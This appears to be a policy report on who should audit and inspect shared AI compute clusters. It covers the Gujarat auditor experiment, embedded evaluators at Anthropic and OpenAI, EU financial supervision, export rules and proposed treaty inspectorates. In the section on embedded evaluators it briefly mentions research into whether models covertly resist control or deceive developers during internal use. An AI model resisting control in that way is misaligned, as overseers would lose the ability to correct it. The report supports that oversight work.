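In a pooled audit, the tenants would pay for the audit and choose the auditor, so the operator could not threaten to take its business elsewhere after an unfavourable report. With SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, the provider hires and pays its examiner, who may hope to be hired again.

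### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors measured pollution from chimneys and waste pipes and sent reports to the regulator, but each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee.

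The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly placed about half in a reformed system and left the rest under the old rules. In the reformed system, they assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one. Every auditor received the same fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Independent technical staff then repeated some of the readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the repeated ones.

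Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, a pattern that honest measurement would be unlikely to produce.

Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character or skill. Emissions in the reformed group also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from the average), and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

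The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment did not measure how much each one contributed. Auditors who were assigned at random but not back-checked might have invented readings without visiting the plant. Back-checks might have been less effective if the plant still chose the next year's auditor.

### From chimneys to clusters

The experiment is strong evidence that an auditor who depends on the audited company for work may give false reports. It is weaker evidence of how common this is among accounting firms that check data centres. Those firms risk their licences and reputations, and their clients' customers sometimes read the reports closely. The fees in Gujarat were also often too low to pay for real measurements. Nobody has repeated the experiment with cloud auditors, so the 80% figure cannot be assumed to hold for them.

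Back-checks would work well for some cluster evidence. If an auditor reported 300 serial numbers and had invented 15 of them, a second team that reread a random 60 would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false entry. The second team could also recalculate the fingerprint of a log or rerun a recorded job, provided the operator kept the records until both teams had seen them. An opinion such as "management takes safety seriously" gives a second team nothing precise to measure.

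Paying for audits centrally would be relatively easy. If a year of audits cost $10 million, a charge of $100 per chip would cover it in the hypothetical cluster. That is less than nine hours' rent for one chip at the rate Google pays SpaceX. The operator could collect the money, as long as somebody else chose the auditors and decided whether to pay them.

Assigning auditors at random is harder. A state with many environmental auditors can draw names from a list, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an estimate that only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI. Excluding those with ties to a tenant or its competitors would leave even fewer. An operator may also object to letting a firm it did not choose see several companies' secrets.

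Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish a plant or even close it, which probably helps explain why more truthful reports led to less pollution. An audit that an operator orders for its customers has no such backing, though a large tenant can threaten to leave.

Anthropic has proposed that the largest AI developers be subject to something similar to the first of Gujarat's reforms. They would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would prevent "evaluator shopping", the search for the most lenient auditor, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have enough money. In the programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI have started themselves,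 however, each company chose its own evaluators.

### Assurance levels for AI companies

Auditors of AI developers look at more than security. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels for how much confidence a reader can place in an audit. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. At higher levels, auditors see more non-public information, examine more of the organisation and accept fewer claims without checking them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

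AAL-4 calls for short-notice visits and destructive tests of chips because auditors at this level must be able to detect a company that is actively deceiving them, and such a company could forge any document. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-4 out of reach for now because the technical tools are immature and no audit organisation is ready to do the work.

A tenant of a shared cluster may need other companies' consent for an audit. If OpenAI wanted an AAL-4 audit of its work at Abilene, it could give the auditors access to its own code and offices, but Oracle owns the chips they would need to cut open. Oracle would have to agree to let the auditors destroy those chips, and the building's owner would have to admit the auditors at short notice.

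### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow their progress and proposed that outside evaluators work within the companies to verify the slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff.

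Earlier evaluators usually saw only a finished model, often for a few days. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model over five business days before its release. SecureBio got four days and reduced its work to fit. NPR notes that such evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for them.

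More time with the finished model would solve only part of the problem. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the most serious failures may happen while a company uses a model internally, well before release. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model does not examine. Apollo cites the Hugging Face incident as one that final testing could not have caught.

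Two weeks after they were made, the chief executives' pledges became part of a voluntary political agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. In it, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia committed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* present the companies' programmes partly as ways of meeting the accord.

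SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the accord, but Oracle and Crusoe did not, so auditors cannot use it to gain access to the Abilene site through its operator or the owner of its buildings. The clause also concerns the signatories' own safety practices, so an evaluator of SpaceXAI would not automatically gain the right to examine Anthropic's jobs on SpaceX's chips.

The table shows who was working with the two developers by late November 2026.

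| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture's AI business, Faculty | Anthropic | Testing models and their safeguards | Anthropic pays; terms still developing |
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six people, access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
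| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly resist control | Six people for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Chooses its priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysing models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

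### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work directly for now, though it told AFP that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources (*Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's products by large companies.

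On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for independent evaluators. They wanted evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. NPR found that the two companies' announcements did not address the conflict.

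METR is better placed because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work. But it uses computing credits and unreleased models that the companies provide for free, and has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff, and several of its people have close friends or partners at AI companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff.

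Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks its role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Such work may still make the models safer, but it is not an independent audit.

None of these arrangements has all the protections tested in Gujarat. The developers choose their evaluators, and no second team routinely repeats the measurements. METR relies on donations instead of direct fees from developers, but Anthropic and OpenAI can still decide whether to invite it again.

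Evaluators who work beside the staff may also come to identify with them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors get a desk, join the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, which makes this problem harder to avoid. Rotating the evaluators is the obvious compromise, but each new team would have to learn the company from the beginning.

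### Access and the right to publish

By October, Anthropic had given METR's six evaluators company computers and office space. The evaluators could not see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This employee-like access would not be enough for an inspector to verify workloads, because without the architecture it would be difficult to re-execute a training job or check its declared number of operations.

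Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier have a narrow task and need permission to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without permission, but Anthropic may remove confidential details. METR is in the third tier, which has much wider access and similar publication rights. It can publicly challenge a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

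Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic had such control over a METR study that began before the embedded programme. For about 11 weeks, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

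Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up too, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean outsiders mostly have to take the conclusion on trust. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

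METR disagreed with its host, Anthropic, despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This shows that Anthropic allowed METR to publish at least one unwelcome conclusion, but it doesn't prove that METR would publish every serious finding.

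OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower than Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations really seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that the industry does not yet have standards for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

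The rules for conversations matter most to potential whistleblowers. OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to speak with Apollo's evaluators. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI has to be involved before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who fears the company's reaction would probably stay away. The evaluators can ask to speak to more people, but OpenAI then learns whom they want to question.

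Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of the work as an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, also describes the conditions for its staff in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

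Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but he concludes that the programme falls short of employee-level access and may be a retreat from Altman's promise. The published terms support his conclusion about access. Whether the programme is a retreat depends on what replaces the pilots, the shortest of which lasts six weeks.

### What an evaluator inside one tenant can see

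An evaluator at Anthropic may be able to follow one training run from the first decision to the finished model, wherever the chips are. In the earlier example of a split training run, a site inspector would see only one of the four accounts, but an evaluator who attends the planning meetings could learn that all four belong to the same project.

The same evaluator would know very little about the cluster's other users. At Colossus II, METR's team could in principle examine Anthropic's work but not xAI's training of Grok 5 on the same site. The team also could not determine whether xAI's staff, who may work for the operator, can access Anthropic's servers.

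In the hypothetical cluster, evaluators inside tenants A and B would have access to the organisations that use 85% of the chips. The other 15,000 chips could still perform 10²⁵ operations in about 19 days. Covering tenant C would take one more team, but no one will place an evaluator in each of a thousand small research projects, so auditing the pool requires the operator's records.

Even A's evaluator depends on A for the list of chips A rents. If A's records show 1% fewer chip-hours in a month than the operator's invoices, the difference equals 600 chips working all month. Neither A's evaluator nor the operator's auditor would notice the gap alone, because each has only one of the two figures. To reveal the gap, A's agreement with its evaluator would have to let the evaluator share the monthly total with someone who also has the operator's invoices.

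## Inspections by regulators and international bodies

A regulator with legal authority over both companies could find such a gap by obtaining and comparing both monthly figures, but existing laws seldom grant that authority. Financial supervisors in Europe have powers over some companies that run data centres, while AI laws mostly give regulators powers over companies that develop models.

### European supervision of cloud providers

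DORA gives banks a contractual right to audit their technology suppliers and lets public officials inspect the most important suppliers directly. The EU's supervisors for banking, insurance and securities markets, the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), decide which suppliers are critical. One of the three becomes the "Lead Overseer" of each critical supplier. A joint examination team assists the Lead Overseer. Its staff come from the ESAs and from the national authorities that supervise the supplier's financial customers.

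The *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) from ESMA, the securities supervisor, names 19 critical suppliers. They include European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as Equinix and InterXion, which rent out data-centre space. OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Crusoe are not on the list. Officials can therefore inspect some operators and building owners under DORA, but they can learn about a tenant only what its operator knows.

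Under the European Union's text, officials investigating a supplier may examine and copy any relevant records, summon its representatives to explain a document, request records of telephone and data traffic, and interview anybody else who agrees. In an inspection, they may enter any of the supplier's business premises. They have to give reasonable notice, except in an emergency or when a warning would make the inspection ineffective. The inspection covers all the systems, networks and data that contribute to services for financial firms. If tenant B used its 25,000 chips only for its own research, the inspection would probably not cover its servers unless they shared equipment with a bank's service.

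A supplier that refuses to cooperate can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for no more than six months. The most it could pay is therefore about 0.5% of its annual turnover, or $300 million for a company with annual sales of $60 billion. The penalty can start only after at least 30 days, by which time B could have completed two training runs of 10²⁵ operations. Losing customers could hurt a supplier more, because national authorities may require banks to end their contracts with a supplier that opposes an inspection.

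It may also be hard to keep a visit secret. Under guidelines reproduced in Better Regulation's *Guideline 8* (2024), the Lead Overseer should tell the national authorities that supervise the supplier's financial customers at least three weeks before an inspection, and name the people who will carry it out. In urgent cases it should tell them as soon as possible. A large cloud provider has customers in many countries, so many officials would know the date.

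The ESAs' joint work programme (2025) planned the first full oversight cycle for 2026, beginning with a risk assessment and an annual plan for each supplier. Alliancy's *Un an après l'application effective de DORA* reports that all 19 suppliers have been under audit since their designation. The audit of Orange, a French telecoms company, had already lasted a year, and Orange did not expect the result before February 2027. Séverine Zerbib, a legal director at its business division, said the auditors had needed time to understand the company. They examined all of Orange, not just her division. Orange reduced about thirty points of concern to nine by improving its governance, procedures and fault tracking. Zerbib hopes future audits will take three to five months.

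Public officials can evidently examine a large operator in depth and get it to change its procedures. But the audit that Alliancy describes covered procedures and contracts, and it is unclear whether officials have yet used their right to enter premises. An audit lasting several months can check how a company handles security faults, but it is far too slow to stop a forbidden training run.

### Sites outside the European Union

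Many of the largest AI clusters are in the United States, where DORA's powers are much weaker. The Lead Overseer may inspect a site outside the EU only if it cannot achieve its aims through the supplier's European subsidiary or premises. The inspection must also be necessary and directly related to services for European financial firms. The supplier must consent, and the other country's authority must not object.

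Oracle's European subsidiary is on the list, but that alone would not allow inspectors to enter the Abilene site. They would first have to show that the site helps to serve European banks or insurers, then obtain Oracle's consent and make sure that the American authorities did not object. OpenAI's training runs there would not meet the first condition. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) similarly report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

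If the Lead Overseer can't visit, it must base its conclusions on the documents it has. It must also record how the lack of access affected its work and take this into account in its recommendations. An inspectorate for AI clusters could adopt the same rule, so that a tenant or operator that refuses inspectors access to a hall does not get the same clean report as one that allows it.

Arranging a visit takes time even between friendly authorities. The ESAs and three British regulators signed a memorandum covering visits in both directions on 12 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers*. The European side typically gives three to six weeks' notice of a visit to a British site, according to Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight*. The British side tries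 to answer within 15 working days if both sides have designated the supplier. The memorandum isn't binding, and the supplier can still refuse a visit.

Britain designates its own critical suppliers. It named four global cloud and technology companies in July 2026 and later added five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, as The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports. British regulators oversee only those companies' services that matter to the whole financial system, so they could examine the platform that processes a bank's payments but would have no reason to examine an AI cluster in the next data hall.

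### Laws on AI developers and exported chips

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is about six times the most that DORA's daily penalties could add up to. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there is little experience of their use.

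The European Commission's powers under the EU AI Act include no express right to enter the data centre where the model runs. If a tenant declared that it had used 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the Act's threshold, the Commission could ask the tenant for its records but would need the operator's cooperation to compare them with the operator's invoices.

American states are also focusing on developers. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, so no company has yet gone through one. California's law provides for a register of AI auditors, which can help a developer or regulator find an auditor but does not by itself give that auditor a right to enter a cluster or see a tenant's work.

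The US government has more leverage over data centres abroad because their operators want American chips. Under its validated end-user programme, an approved foreign buyer can receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In 2024 the Commerce Department extended the programme to data centres, which must accept on-site reviews by American officials. Officials inspect the operator, but they also want to know about its tenants, because a company that cannot legally buy the chips might rent them instead. It is unclear how often officials have conducted these reviews inside a large AI cluster.

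Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), which is based partly on press leaks, describes a draft American export rule from early 2026 with three tiers, measured in Nvidia GB300 GPUs. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 could have used a conditional exemption. Larger buyers would have needed prior approval and would have had to disclose the data centre's purpose, the customers renting its chips and the architecture of their models. Fudan University also expected American officials to claim a right to inspect the servers and read the operating logs. For more than 200,000 chips, the host government would also have had to give security assurances, and the recipient would have had to invest in the American AI industry.

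The hypothetical cluster, with 100,000 chips, would have been in the middle tier if it were abroad and used GB300s. The draft came closer than any of the laws above to covering a whole shared cluster, because one agency would have asked about the chips, the tenants and their workloads together. The government withdrew the draft in March 2026. It was meant to control exports, so it would not have applied to clusters in the United States.

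### Four designs for international inspection

No treaty gives inspectors a right to enter AI clusters in other countries, but several authors have proposed one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an agency that would gain its powers in phases. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's draft treaty to stop the development of AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* summarises the inspections in Plan A, a proposal for joint American and Chinese control of chips. The fourth design is the Uppsala proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

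| Design | Who inspects | Which sites | What inspectors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | A new agency modelled on the IAEA, probably without China at first | The largest clusters | Signs of tampering on random chips or racks |
| MIRI draft | Inspectors for a coalition led by the United States and China | Every site with more than 16 H100-equivalents | How tenants use the chips, and which training methods they use |
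| Plan A | Governments, under an agreement between the United States and China | Chip factories, buyers and data centres | Registration, security, and the code that trains models |
| Uppsala | A new organisation modelled on the OPCW | The most important sites routinely, others after an anomaly or a state's request | Whatever the monitoring data cannot explain |

Belfield's proposed agency would begin with work that governments were already doing, such as testing new models. It would try out inspections only in its fifth and last phase. He points out that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the IAEA was founded.

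Auditors could first check clusters remotely. In one method that Belfield cites, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to a random chip, which has to respond within a set time. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared job. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the method protects the tenant's secrets. But most chips in a shared cluster will be busy with legitimate work, so the auditor would have to compare each result with the operator's report of which chips should have been idle.

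Belfield would persuade countries to accept inspections by making their access to chips depend on it. Members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would export advanced chips only to countries that comply with the agency's rules. A register would track each chip from the factory to its destruction, and auditors would check random entries in person. He thought the register could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A register set up today would also need reports from Oracle and SpaceX, which now run some of the largest clusters.

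The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. At the rate used in earlier calculations, tenant B's chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. Even weekly visits would usually miss a run that short. The draft would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant features in the chips would later take over part of the inspectors' work.

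Under the rule, groups of up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, could stay outside monitored sites. A group of that size would need almost five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which makes the ban hard to evade with one group. But it would need only 18 days to perform 10²², so its owner could still carry out a run that required approval without anyone noticing.

Inspectors under the MIRI draft would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. They would need to understand the tenant's code to do this, so in the hypothetical cluster the same inspectorate might read the code of all three large tenants.

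Plan A would require data centres that train models to publish basic information, such as the size of their training runs, and to prove that they are running the code they claim to run. Under the plan, chips would eventually contain software that lets either the American or the Chinese government stop them at any time. Inspectors would then have to verify that this software works and that nobody else can use it.

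The Uppsala proposal would rely mainly on a monitoring network that combines data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services with information that companies volunteer. On-site inspections would be a second layer, and a right to challenge inspections would be a third. The monitoring network would suit a site with one user. In a shared cluster, however, power and export data cannot show which tenant caused an anomaly, so inspectors would still need the operator's records to know whose servers to visit.

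An agency could also adopt individual tools instead of a complete design. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess countries' nuclear programmes. She scored each one on how complex it would be, whether it needs cooperation between states, who would want to adopt it and how soon it could be ready. A public database of news, patents, shipping records and other open sources scored high because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by developers scored in the middle, and a confidential list of all the hardware in each data centre scored low.

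Krawec gives hardware lists a low score because no central body has the power to demand them, even though operators already keep such lists. A national parliament could require the lists from operators on its own territory without waiting for an international body. A later treaty could then use those records.

### The Uppsala treaty data

Andersson Sundén and colleagues based their proposal on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms, such as rights of inspection, in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. The inspectors could be officials of the states that signed the treaty or staff of an organisation, either an existing one or one that the treaty created. Inspectors who work for an organisation are called institutional.

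Institutional inspectors appear in 47.4% of cases under multilateral treaties and 4.9% under bilateral ones. If these percentages cover all 99 mechanisms, the only whole numbers that fit are 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones. One proposed explanation is that two states can inspect each other, but hundreds of states would find it hard to organise all the visits. Another is that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral organisation's findings as political.

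In the same data, institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The ten clauses that forbid interference with a state's own surveillance, such as satellites, and the seven bans on concealment are all in bilateral treaties. The paper suggests that a multilateral AI treaty should protect such surveillance too, because states will probably collect some of the evidence about computing themselves.

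These correlations in historical data do not show which kind of inspection works best, because the percentages reflect what negotiators wrote into treaties, not how many violations inspectors found or missed. The treaties also differ in many ways besides the number of members. The IAEA, for example, monitors declared nuclear material at fixed sites, where cameras and seals are useful. That may explain much of the difference in remote monitoring, regardless of who employs the inspectors.

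The sample has other limits. The 99 mechanisms come from only 33 treaties, and mechanisms that the same negotiators wrote for the same treaty are not independent evidence. The sample also omits negotiations that failed because states couldn't agree on inspections, since these produced no treaty. The figures show ample precedent for an international inspectorate, though more than half of the multilateral mechanisms had none. They don't measure how likely an inspectorate would be to catch tenant B.

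### Espionage

Governments and companies may fear that inspectors will steal secrets. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention because they were worried about their trade secrets. Belfield expects similar worries about AI. He says the agency he proposes would probably begin with American allies only, partly because of concern about Chinese espionage.

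He proposes inspecting only the largest clusters and limiting the work to narrow questions, such as whether somebody has tampered with the monitoring features on a randomly chosen chip. This approach suits hardware checks, because the state of a chip reveals little about the model it runs, but it suits the MIRI draft poorly, because inspectors would have to study the training methods in use to recognise a forbidden one. Leaving China out would reduce the risk of espionage, but the agency then could not verify anything about the country that many of its members would most want to check.

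Inspecting a shared cluster can expose the secrets of tenants whose governments may not have signed the inspection agreement. If one tenant is American and another is Japanese, for example, a U.S. signature on the agreement does not settle what inspectors may learn about the Japanese tenant.

### One-sided transparency

Inspections can give one country information about others without giving them anything comparable in return. Fudan University objects to the withdrawn American rule on these grounds, arguing that it would have turned data centres in Europe and Southeast Asia into an American "enclave" in practice, even though they remained on their own countries' soil. It gives the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to provide Microsoft with 200,000 GB300s. An operator that refused to name its customers would have had trouble getting chips, and one that named them might have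 lost their trust.

Fudan is a Chinese university, and China is the main target of the American export controls. But some American critics had a related concern. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official quoted in the article, thought the rule could help prevent the spread of technology but warned that the government might use it as leverage over allies.

One option is to make inspections mutual. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each verify the other's compliance, although smaller members would still answer to a council led by those two countries. The neutral organisation in the Uppsala proposal would, at least formally, treat members more equally. Neither arrangement would help a country whose data centres are subject to American export checks today. A smaller step would be to let the host country's officials accompany the inspectors. Under DORA, an agreement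 with a non-EU country can already allow one of that country's representatives to join a European inspection.

### Concentration of power

Critics of Plan A compared its chip controls to a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States has long regulated potentially addictive medicines in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies have to register, keep their stock secure and submit to inspections, and most other people hardly notice. Astral Codex Ten guesses that the plan would raise the chip industry's regulatory burden from about the 50th to the 95th percentile among American industries.

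The comparison is convincing for registration and site visits, but not for the off switch. A drug inspector can close one pharmacy, whereas two governments with Plan A's software could stop data centres around the world. If the software could not stop one tenant's chips separately, an order against tenant B would also halt A's training and C's services. Requiring several parties to approve each order, as Baker and colleagues suggest, would reduce the risk of abuse but slow the response to an emergency.

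Plan A itself raises concerns about concentration of power and tries to limit it by requiring companies to publish the research behind their models, so that others with enough computing could build something similar. It predicts that by 2035, under the plan, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much computing as the leading developer. Astral Codex Ten is less confident, warning that a government could adopt the plan's ban on new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without the duty to publish research. An agreement could reduce this danger by making the inspection powers lapse if the other parts do not take effect.

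### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

Under the Uppsala proposal, anomalies in the monitoring data would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments may be afraid to demand one. Much of the political argument would then happen earlier, when the triggers are set. A state that expects to be under suspicion will want only the largest anomalies to trigger an inspection, while its rivals will want a more sensitive setting and will have to accept more false alarms. The proposal acknowledges that how to calibrate the triggers is still to be worked out.

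Automatic triggers also work only where there are instruments. The MIRI draft lists challenge inspections among the ways to find hidden chips. Hidden sites have no instruments to trigger an inspection, so someone has to act on a satellite image or a tip from an employee. DORA lets the Lead Overseer decide for itself when to inspect, so no accuser is needed. An international agency could have the same authority, but states would have to grant it in advance, knowing that the agency might use it against them.

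### Who should check which claim

None of these bodies is well placed to check everything in a shared cluster. A regulator has legal authority but may lack technical access, while an auditor or embedded evaluator may have good access but depend on the company's goodwill. The table assigns each claim to a party that could get the evidence and would gain little from a false answer. No law yet divides the work this way. The table assumes a commercial cluster in one country. Under a treaty, international inspectors could repeat a sample of the national regulator's checks.

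| Claim | Party best placed to check it | Reason | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared chips are there | The national regulator's site inspectors | They can have a legal right to enter every hall, whoever rents it | The operator's inventory and the chip makers' sales records |
| The tenants are who they say they are | The national regulator's records office | It can link accounts with several operators to one owner | Ownership and billing records from every operator |
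| The workloads are as declared | A technical inspectorate independent of the operator and the tenants | The operator may compete with the tenant, and the tenant may have something to hide | The tenant's code and the operator's logs, with fingerprints made in advance |
| Isolation between tenants holds | An auditor that the tenants choose and pay jointly | The tenants have the most to lose if isolation fails | The operator's settings, and repeat tests by the regulator |
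| The parties meet their safety and security duties | The AI regulator | It can question the developer about its models and require evidence about the site's security | Embedded evaluators' findings and the joint auditor's report on the operator |

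## Staffing the inspections

A national regulator that took on these checks would first have to hire a wider mix of specialists than the IAEA has. The IAEA has recruited mostly physicists, chemists and engineers, who can all learn the same methods of measuring nuclear material, but a specialist who can recognise an altered server in a shared cluster may know nothing about company ownership. The list below is inferred from the tasks rather than based on existing practice.

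| Skill | Main tasks | Where the work can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Read serial numbers, check seals, recognise altered servers | On site |
| Networks | Trace cables, read switch settings | Cables on site, settings remotely |
| Machine learning | Judge whether code and chip use fit the declared job, supervise re-execution | Remotely, or in a closed room if the code may not leave |
| Security | Test isolation, check locks and access rights | Partly remotely |
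| Accounting | Compare invoices, trace owners, add up chip-hours | Remotely |
| Interviewing | Question guards, engineers and managers separately | In person |
| Law | Check the authority to enter, interpret contracts, respond to refusals | Remotely, on call during visits |

Five people could cover the work on site if the interviewer also led the team. The accountant and the lawyer could serve several teams from an office. Remote work still depends on someone in the building, because an operator could send a remote engineer the settings of a different switch. The network specialist on site should connect to the correct switch and confirm that its settings match those the operator sent.

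A team of five inspectors is large by nuclear standards. An older IAEA page lists one or two inspectors for a normal visit and up to ten for a complex facility.

### How many inspectors

The number of inspectors follows from the amount of work and the time each person has for it:

inspectors = (sites × visits a year × team size × days per visit) ÷ available days per inspector

Suppose an inspectorate covers 50 sites and sends a team of five to each site six times a year. Each visit takes each inspector ten days, including preparation and reporting, so the work comes to 15,000 inspector-days a year. If each inspector has 120 working days a year left after leave, training and office duties, the inspectorate needs 125 inspectors.

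All five inputs are assumptions. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they are.

| Input | Assumed value | Plausible range | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 50 | 20 to 86 | 50 to 215 |
| Visits a year | 6 | 4 to 28 | 83 to 583 |
| Team size | 5 | 2 to 10 | 50 to 250 |
| Days per visit | 10 | 5 to 15 | 63 to 188 |
| Available days | 120 | 160 to 100 | 94 to 150 |

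A 10% increase in any of the first four inputs adds 10% to the staff. The number of visits matters most because it has the widest plausible range. An inspectorate that can rely on good records may need only four visits a year, but one that has to catch 30-day violations in progress needs 28 and therefore far more staff.

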